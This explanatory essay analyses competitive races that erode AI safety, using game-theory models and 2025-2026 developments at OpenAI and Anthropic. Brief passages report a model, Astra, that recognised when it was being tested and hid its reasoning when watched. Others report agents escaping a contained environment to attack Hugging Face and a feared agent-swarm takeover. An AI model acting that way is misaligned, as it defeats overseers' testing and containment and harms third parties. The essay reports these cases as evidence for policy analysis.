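# How social science can reduce safety-harming races in AI development

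## What is a race that harms AI safety, and how do social scientists study one?

A safety-harming race is a competition in which each side takes less care than it would if it could count on its rivals to take care too. In artificial intelligence (AI), the competitors are developers, meaning the companies, laboratories and state projects that build advanced AI systems. Taking care means testing a system for safety and security, studying its likely effects on society before release, and delaying or abandoning it if the results are bad. It may also mean pacing, which is limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. All of this takes money and, above all, time, and a developer that expects a large reward for being first has little time to spare.

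Such a race can start without anyone being reckless. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how one company cuts back on safety work to move faster, which lowers its rivals' chances of finishing ahead, so they cut back too in order to catch up. If they all cut back equally, each ends up in roughly the same position as before, but with a riskier product.

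Governments face similar pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that many policymakers since 2022 have embraced removing safety oversight for fear that China or the United States will dominate AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) presents a debate over whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities).

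### How it differs from other kinds of competition

Most rivalry between firms does the public good. In a price war, every firm would prefer that they all kept prices high, but customers gain, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end it. A safety-harming race leaves both the firms and the public worse off. The public is harmed because of an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault in 2018, the danger extended to pedestrians who had never bought a Volkswagen. Askell and colleagues give a similar example from AI, in which biased software for pre-trial risk assessment harms the people accused of crimes, not the institutions that buy it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper about states, attributes the rush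 to deploy risky technology to the combination of externalities and competition.

Some races reward safety. If customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and will pay more for the safe one, a developer that wants to win has a reason to test thoroughly. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't cut safety to a minimum is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures. They doubt that these pressures are strong enough yet in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge a complex machine-learning system, and it is dangerous to rely on learning from accidents when one might be irreversible. A large enough disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer can pay, which makes the threat of a lawsuit a weaker deterrent.

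The incentive to race also depends on how much a lead is worth. Developers have less reason to hurry when latecomers can easily copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line and that knowledge spreads quickly. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, the first model of that type. But a race can harm safety without a finish line. Askell and colleagues observe that companies can race indefinitely just to stay ahead, and that a small gap keeps up the pressure. The quick spread of knowledge is a reason to doubt that a lead is worth a great deal, but developers act on the belief that it is, whether or not they are right.

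"Arms race" has a narrower meaning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of rival states. Defence budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year, and in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, so Scharre concluded that no AI arms race existed. The figure is old, but the distinction between an arms race and a race that harms safety does not depend on it. Rival armies can be in an arms race and still test their missiles thoroughly, while companies that make no weapons can skimp on testing to get ahead of each other.

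Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" for military AI. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure and prompt it to respond. The dilemma becomes a safety-harming race if the other state responds by fielding a system before testing is complete.

### Two games in one table

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain simply why developers may stop being careful. Suppose that developers A and B each decide whether to finish their safety tests or cut corners. In the invented payoffs below, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

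| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 points by taking care and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners either way, and so does B, so both cut corners and get 1 each when they could have had 3. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by defecting (here, cutting corners) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. There is also an externality: if A switches to cutting corners while B takes care, A gains 1 point and B loses 3. The table leaves out any harm to the public.

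The game changes if just one payoff does. If customers desert a developer that skipped its tests whenever a tested product is on sale, cutting corners against a careful rival might earn 2 instead of 4. Mutual care is then a Nash equilibrium, because a developer that abandoned it would fall from 3 to 2. Mutual corner-cutting is still an equilibrium too, because a developer that took care alone would fall from 1 to 0. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each developer prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

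Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B taking care. Taking care gives A an expected 3*p* in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners gives 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always one point better, however much A trusts B. In the assurance game, cutting corners gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so taking care is better once *p* exceeds one half. Researchers disagree about which game AI development resembles, and a good deal of policy depends on the answer.

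Who suffers from an accident also affects how attractive it is to cut corners on safety. Private risk falls only on the side that cut corners, while shared risk falls on everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a laboratory game with private risk, in which each unsafe choice raises a player's own chance of a setback but not the opponent's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, uses shared risk, with a payoff of zero for every team if the winner's system causes a disaster. Private risk discourages a developer from cutting corners. Shared risk does so only weakly, because the developer bears a fraction of the damage and cannot escape a rival's accident by being careful itself.

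### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues replace the invented numbers with letters. A developer gets *a* if both sides take care, *b* if it takes care alone, *c* if it cuts corners alone and *d* if both cut corners. Care is then the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five quantities in the inequality corresponds to a condition that makes cooperation more likely. Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of care, and companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over everything else.

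High trust means a high *p*. Developers can raise it by explaining their release decisions or letting outsiders into their laboratories. If these steps are not enough, the parties need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping an agreement.

Shared upside means that *a*, the gain when everyone takes care, is large. Joint projects that apply AI to health or sustainability would make that gain more concrete, as would customers who pay more for safe systems.

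Low exposure means that *b* is not too bad, so a careful developer loses little if its rival turns out to be careless. Joint safety research helps because useful results make it easier for a developer to be careful when its rival is not. In race models, enmity is how much worse off a side is when a rival succeeds than when it succeeds itself. Greater enmity makes it harder to be careful, because a developer has more to lose by slowing down.

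Low advantage means that *c*, the reward for exploiting a careful rival, is small. Legal liability for harm reduces this reward. A close contest between the leading developers increases it, because a minor shortcut may change who is in front.

Shared downside is a low *d*, which means developers expect a bad outcome if all of them cut corners. The worse they expect it to be, the more they have to gain from avoiding it. Research that exposed biased AI in criminal justice alerted many people in the field to the harm careless work can do.

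How much these levers help depends on the game. In the assurance game above, raising *a* from 3 to 4 cuts the trust required from one half to one third, and lowering *c* from 2 to 1 has the same effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, more trust doesn't help unless the payoffs change. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real developers can choose among more than two levels of care, may neglect safety without deciding to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival kept its word. They add that the one-shot version probably makes the problem look harder than it is, because developers interact repeatedly and can respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

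The five conditions leave the origin of developers' preferences largely unexplained. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, separates extrinsic measures, which act on developers from outside, from intrinsic measures, which change what developers want. Bans on certain designs and subsidies for safe ones are extrinsic. Both are based on the assumption that developers are reluctant, so someone generally has to check compliance. Intrinsic measures include professional norms, stigma against careless work, and messages from people researchers respect. Either kind of measure could turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game. A 2-point fine on a developer that cuts corners against a careful rival would be enough, as would an equally strong distaste among its own staff for winning that way.

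Baum mainly argues that a community's reaction to an outside measure can decide whether it works. Laws requiring people to clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement, whereas a ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags in protest. These analogies come from outside AI, and the flag example reports a common belief, so they show that a backlash is possible, but not how likely one is among AI researchers. Baum therefore calls for studies of the social psychology of AI research communities. Askell and colleagues have a related worry about their own method, which is that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make this true.

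### How researchers study races

To build a formal model, researchers describe the players, choices and payoffs mathematically and derive what the players would do. They can then prove that a conclusion follows from their assumptions and identify which assumption it depends on. The model cannot show that real developers fit those assumptions, such as Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that every team has the same enmity towards every other.

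In a laboratory experiment, the researcher changes one feature of a situation and watches what people do. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the rules of their race fixed and varied only the maximum private risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The results supported neither of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Unsafe choices were about as common at 60 percent as at 90, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their behaviour. The other patterns they report come from exploratory analysis and need to be tested in a new experiment. Such experiments give good evidence about cause and effect among the participants. Their external validity, meaning how far a result in one setting holds in another, is uncertain when the participants are individuals playing for small stakes and the research question is about companies or states.

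A natural experiment estimates cause and effect using a change or difference the researcher did not create. If one region opens an industry to competition and a similar neighbouring region does not, a later gap in accident rates is evidence of how competition affects safety in real organisations with high stakes. But the regions may differ in other ways, and any conclusion about AI is still an inference from another industry.

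Historical cases offer detail that statistics leave out. The programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre cites a government investigation that found schedule pressure was to blame. A case like this can show how haste leads developers to skip tests, but not what would have happened without the haste. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so this case is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry than about the effects of time pressure.

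Surveys let researchers study many organisations at once. They can ask engineers whether deadlines have shortened their testing, and ask again a year later to see whether the answers have changed. But respondents may not know why their employer acted as it did, and a survey that finds a widespread belief that competition harms safety does not measure the harm itself.

In a role-play simulation, people act as company heads or national leaders in an unfolding scenario, so researchers can explore events that have not happened yet. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, held between 2020 and 2024. Players running technology firms generally ended up racing each other, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. But the designers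 had built the game around race-like conditions, the players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and the findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped to design the game. Such simulations are more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

In fieldwork, a researcher spends weeks or months inside an organisation, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff. This can reveal who objected to a shortened test and how the objection was handled. Fieldwork covers few organisations, and only those willing to admit an observer. That is a serious limit for studying AI developers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that AI research has grown much more secretive, and that people who rely on public information probably have a flawed picture of what developers are doing.

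## Are AI developers racing now, and is safety suffering for it?

Outsiders can seldom watch an AI developer at work, so they have to rely on company policies, executives' statements and news reports to judge whether it is racing. To show that a race is harming safety, this evidence would have to establish that a developer speeds up because of its rivals, that speeding up makes it less careful, and that it would have been more careful without them. The last claim is the hardest to support because it concerns something that did not happen. A company may hurry to please investors, or because its staff believe their product will save lives, and it would still have those reasons without competitors.

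Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Both wrote rules that let them take less care if rivals left them little choice. Both also paused or delayed work on new models in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves.

### Do rivals set the pace?

Executives say competition pushes them towards risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's dangers more acute. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards.

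Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, that describes an assurance game, since assurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. The executives' statements also fit an assurance game, but they are weak evidence for one, because a developer that planned to exploit a careful rival would have good reason to say the same things.

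The leading companies are close enough for small delays to matter. A six-week delay, for example, would halve a three-month lead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

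The effect of rivals is hard to isolate in accounts of particular releases. A magazine feature reposted on Readwise describes Anthropic rushing to release its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet while competitors rushed out their own. Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Both the competition and the investment round gave Anthropic reason to hurry, and the investors may have cared about speed because there were rivals.

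A developer that pauses alone could soon fall much further behind than it would today. Rodriguez (2026) argues in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that if OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if a competitor had AI that could do all the work of AI research, it might make several months' progress in that time and keep pulling away. This is a thought experiment, and nobody had built such a system by the end of November 2026.

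### Safety rules that refer to rivals

Developers publish voluntary policies, called safety frameworks, on how they will test dangerous models and what safeguards those models need. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that the company could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez cites this as a sign that companies have written their own rules to allow for competitive pressure.

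The clause makes one developer's care depend on another's, as happens in a safety-harming race. But it only gives OpenAI permission, and Rodriguez doesn't describe the company ever using it. It might even discourage a rival from cutting corners, because the rival would gain less if OpenAI could follow. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

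Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If that is right, the company is most willing to pause when doing so would least harm its competitive position, as a developer under competitive pressure would be.

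However, a weaker promise is not always a sign of competition. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs to test for, by the time it built a model that needed the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having published the fourth-level tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. A company may abandon a promise because a rival is catching up or because the promise was badly designed, and outsiders usually can't tell which by comparing two versions of a policy.

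### Does a faster pace mean less care?

Safety work takes time and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to build a more capable model. Constantin reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in 2026 has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. These are reasons to expect a hurried developer to skimp on safety, but they don't show that any developer has done so.

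Anthropic's experience of slowing down is more informative. In late 2026 the company postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model. Amodei said the delay had made it easier to assign extra staff to monitoring and security, and to track down and repair more than 18,000 internal security issues (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026). If Anthropic would not otherwise have fixed most of those issues, it was leaving a lot of security work undone at its normal pace. But the count is the company's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were, and no one can know how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

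OpenAI's release of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, is harder to interpret. Rodriguez says the researchers testing Astra found that it detected about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour less reassuring. It also wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

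A more cautious developer might have waited, but more weeks of the same tests might not have resolved the doubt, because the tests had become unreliable. So the case is better evidence that OpenAI accepted a risk than that it ran out of time. A record of a developer dropping planned tests to meet a deadline, like the one investigators found for the V-22 Osprey, would be much stronger evidence of haste, though even that would not show that a rival caused it.

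### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always override caution. OpenAI voluntarily stopped work several times in 2026. That summer, a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a contained test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some work on advanced models that could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

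On 7 August the company also paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

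Later that month OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for models it was preparing to deploy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reported that the company was still holding back its largest planned run of such training. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman say in OpenAI's post that this came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure.

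Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Reuters adds that the company had put off full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pre-training.

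It is not clear that investors punish this kind of restraint. Martin calls the market a strong incentive against slowing down and notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay. Anthropic went public in November. According to WPXI, its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about why the price rose, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders always want more speed.

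The pauses are good evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always stop developers from pausing. A race could still be harming safety, because a developer that pauses for two weeks might have paused for two months if its rivals had paused too. OpenAI's August pauses also followed an attack by its own agents, so they may show only that an alarming enough incident can interrupt a race.

Anthropic's new waiting period suggests how large the remaining effect of competition might be. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Reuters took the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and from the race. A developer taking less care alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone is close to the definition of a safety-harming race. But the gap is an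 imprecise measure of competition's effect. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, and a company gives up little by recommending a long wait that no law yet requires.

### Can competition make developers more careful?

Amodei believes that competition can spread responsible practices, and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives an example from recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

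Events in late 2026 offer some support. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in (Alberto, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot. Anthropic took a step towards safety and its main rival followed within weeks, the opposite of developers cutting corners to keep up. However, OpenAI also had the attack on Hugging Face to answer for, so it might have let evaluators in without Anthropic's example.

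Leading by example has a drawback. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that Anthropic leads other companies to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the better practices don't justify the racing. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

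### Proposals to slow everyone down

Two concerns led Amodei to call for pacing in September. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, possibly faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had stronger models to study.

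Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. By the end of November, the leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

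In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a law might contain risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. WPXI reports that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

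Altman and Brockman published their proposals on the same day. They want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

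Both proposals aim to keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. In Askell and colleagues' inequality, embedded evaluators would raise *p*, a developer's confidence that its rivals are taking care. A legal power to block training would lower *c*, the reward for being the only developer to cut corners. The proposals differ over how much competition should remain. Altman and Brockman stress that rivalry drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and they propose shared standards within a competitive industry. Amodei places more emphasis on slowing the industry by law.

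### What the sceptics say

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which dominant firms shape their industry's rules to suit themselves (Axios, reposted by Ya Libnan, 2026). He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which take a smaller share of a large company's revenue. For instance, a $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but all the revenue of one earning $10 million. Sacks added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Axios noted in response that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

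Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and he calls the unregulated race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei wrote his September essay, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead.

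These objections matter more for how rules are designed than for whether a race exists. A regulation can protect the public and still profit a company, and Karpf accepts that competition is dangerous but distrusts the people who now say so. The sceptics give good reason, though, to discount what executives say about competitive pressure, since those statements support the rules the executives are asking for. Costly actions, such as delaying a training run, deserve more weight, although they can also improve a company's reputation just before or after it sells shares.

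### Why the record cannot show what competition caused

Companies choose what to disclose, so the public record may make developers look more careful than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses, but a developer that had dropped a test to beat a rival would have little reason to announce it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company that wants regulation has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to be careful when its rivals are not.

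There is also no obvious comparison group, because every leading developer has rivals. Comparing one company before and after competition intensified helps little, because its models, staff and customers changed over the same period. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the whole industry at once, so the effect of one company's caution on another is hard to separate from the effect of the attack itself.

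Developers can also speed up for reasons unrelated to their rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. Its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to WPXI. A company with no competitors might have welcomed the same help. It might also have spent more of the saved time on safety work, but METR's estimate doesn't show whether it would have.

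### What data would allow a proper test

Researchers would need dated records for many models, including the original testing plan and planned release date, every change to either, the tests the developer completed, the staff and computing power it assigned to safety, and the problems that emerged after release. Testing time alone would be a poor measure, because a developer that automates its tests can finish sooner without taking less care. A list of the planned tests that the developer skipped would be more useful.

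They would also need events that increased competition without directly changing anything else. A rival's surprise launch is a good candidate. Suppose a developer has one model two weeks from release and another six months away when a rival launches something better. If the developer then drops tests for the nearly finished model but keeps those for the later one, competition is a plausible cause, because a new safety rule or a general staff shortage would probably have affected both. One such case would be weak evidence, but the same pattern across dozens of launches at several companies would be hard to explain any other way.

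Outsiders have begun to get the kind of access this would take. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate the company's rate of progress. OpenAI's pilot brings in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If evaluators like these could also record testing plans and release decisions, and publish them after a delay to protect trade secrets, they could supply much of the missing data. OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity over time. Comparable figures from other developers would help show whether one company speeds up when another pulls ahead. But perplexity measures capability, so researchers would still need the testing records to learn whether any company had become less careful.

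## Why would a developer that values safety cut it?

A developer can want to avoid a disaster and still take risks that make one more likely. In formal models, a small shortcut may improve a developer's chance of winning the race by enough to outweigh the added risk, and that can stay true for every developer until all of them have become quite careless. These models offer a way to explain the exceptions for competition in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules without assuming that the companies' warnings about AI are insincere.

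### A race between teams that all want to avoid disaster

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems never run.

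The maximum *μ* represents how much capability matters in the race. Abandoning every precaution raises a team's score by 1 point. If *μ* is 10, differences in capability usually matter far more than that, but if *μ* is 1, a careless team can overtake a much more capable one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

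In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams all have the same information, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its score rises by *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. If it wins, it can expect a payoff of about *s*. If a rival wins, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing, and the shortcut brings an expected gain of

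*ε* × *se*/*μ*.

The shortcut also has a cost. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

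If two teams with *μ* = 1 and an enmity (*e*) of 1 both start at a safety level of 0.9, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.009 and loses 0.005, so it makes the cut. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain has shrunk to 0.005 and equals the loss, because winning is worth less when the race is more likely to end in disaster. The teams settle there, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. That chance rises to 80 percent with five teams and falls to zero with two teams and an enmity of 0.5.

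The two fierce rivals would both prefer a safer race, because each has an expected payoff of 0.25 in equilibrium and would get 0.5 if both chose total safety. But if one team returned to total safety alone, it would win only one race in eight, and its payoff would fall to 0.125. The chance of disaster would fall only slightly, from 50 to about 44 percent.

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for the real industry. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help.

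### Three ways to make the race safer

Raising *μ* makes shortcuts less useful. If *μ* were 2 instead of 1, the two fierce rivals would choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology itself largely determines *μ*, but funders could favour research approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

Enmity is easier to influence. Developers could reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same factors to analyse a proposal for sharing very large AI profits, adds that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first isn't especially valuable, or if a disaster would damage an economy they depend on. The effect of lower enmity depends on the number of teams. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger with two teams and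 *μ* = 1, but with five teams it only lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent.

The remaining way to reduce the danger is to lower *n*, the number of teams, most obviously by having teams merge. This helps because the cost term, *ε*/*n*, shrinks as *n* grows. A team's own shortcut harms it only if it wins, so a team with many rivals has less to lose from being careless. The one exception in the model is when teams know their own capability but not their rivals', and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be capable enough to win without taking risks.

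Mergers may also achieve less than the formula suggests. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but maybe not by much, because the alternative might be several well-regulated projects competing to be safer.

### What happens when more firms share the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm.

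If one firm owned all the industry's chips, it would have no rivals to beat, so the only benefit of speed would be getting the prize sooner. If ten firms shared the same chips, speed would also help each firm beat the other nine to the prize. Each firm would then have a new reason to move chips from safety to speed, and the industry would do less safety work with the same resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting up the industry this way increases both its total speed and the risk of doom when AGI arrives.

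When enough firms compete, they may race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which this happens. In smaller markets, firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

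In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 10 points to the firm that builds it, and doom is worth −10 points to every firm. If the chance of doom is 20 percent, building AGI is worth 8 − 2 = 6 points. If competition raises the chance to 60 percent, building it is worth 4 − 6 = −2. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue still faces a 60 percent chance of doom and has no chance of gaining the 10 points, so it expects −6. The firm therefore does better by building AGI than by dropping out, even though it would prefer that the race had never begun.

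This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. Sacks saw regulatory capture in Amodei's proposals. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support common rules because the rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Firms could want that relief without being public-spirited or planning to harm smaller competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further with a related model in which the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

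The critical market size also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk of doom when there are few firms and increases it when there are many. A plausible explanation is that in a market below the critical size, each firm has a valuable prize to protect, and more chips let it do safety work without falling behind, while in a market above that size, firms are mainly trying not to lose to each other, so they use the extra chips to go faster.

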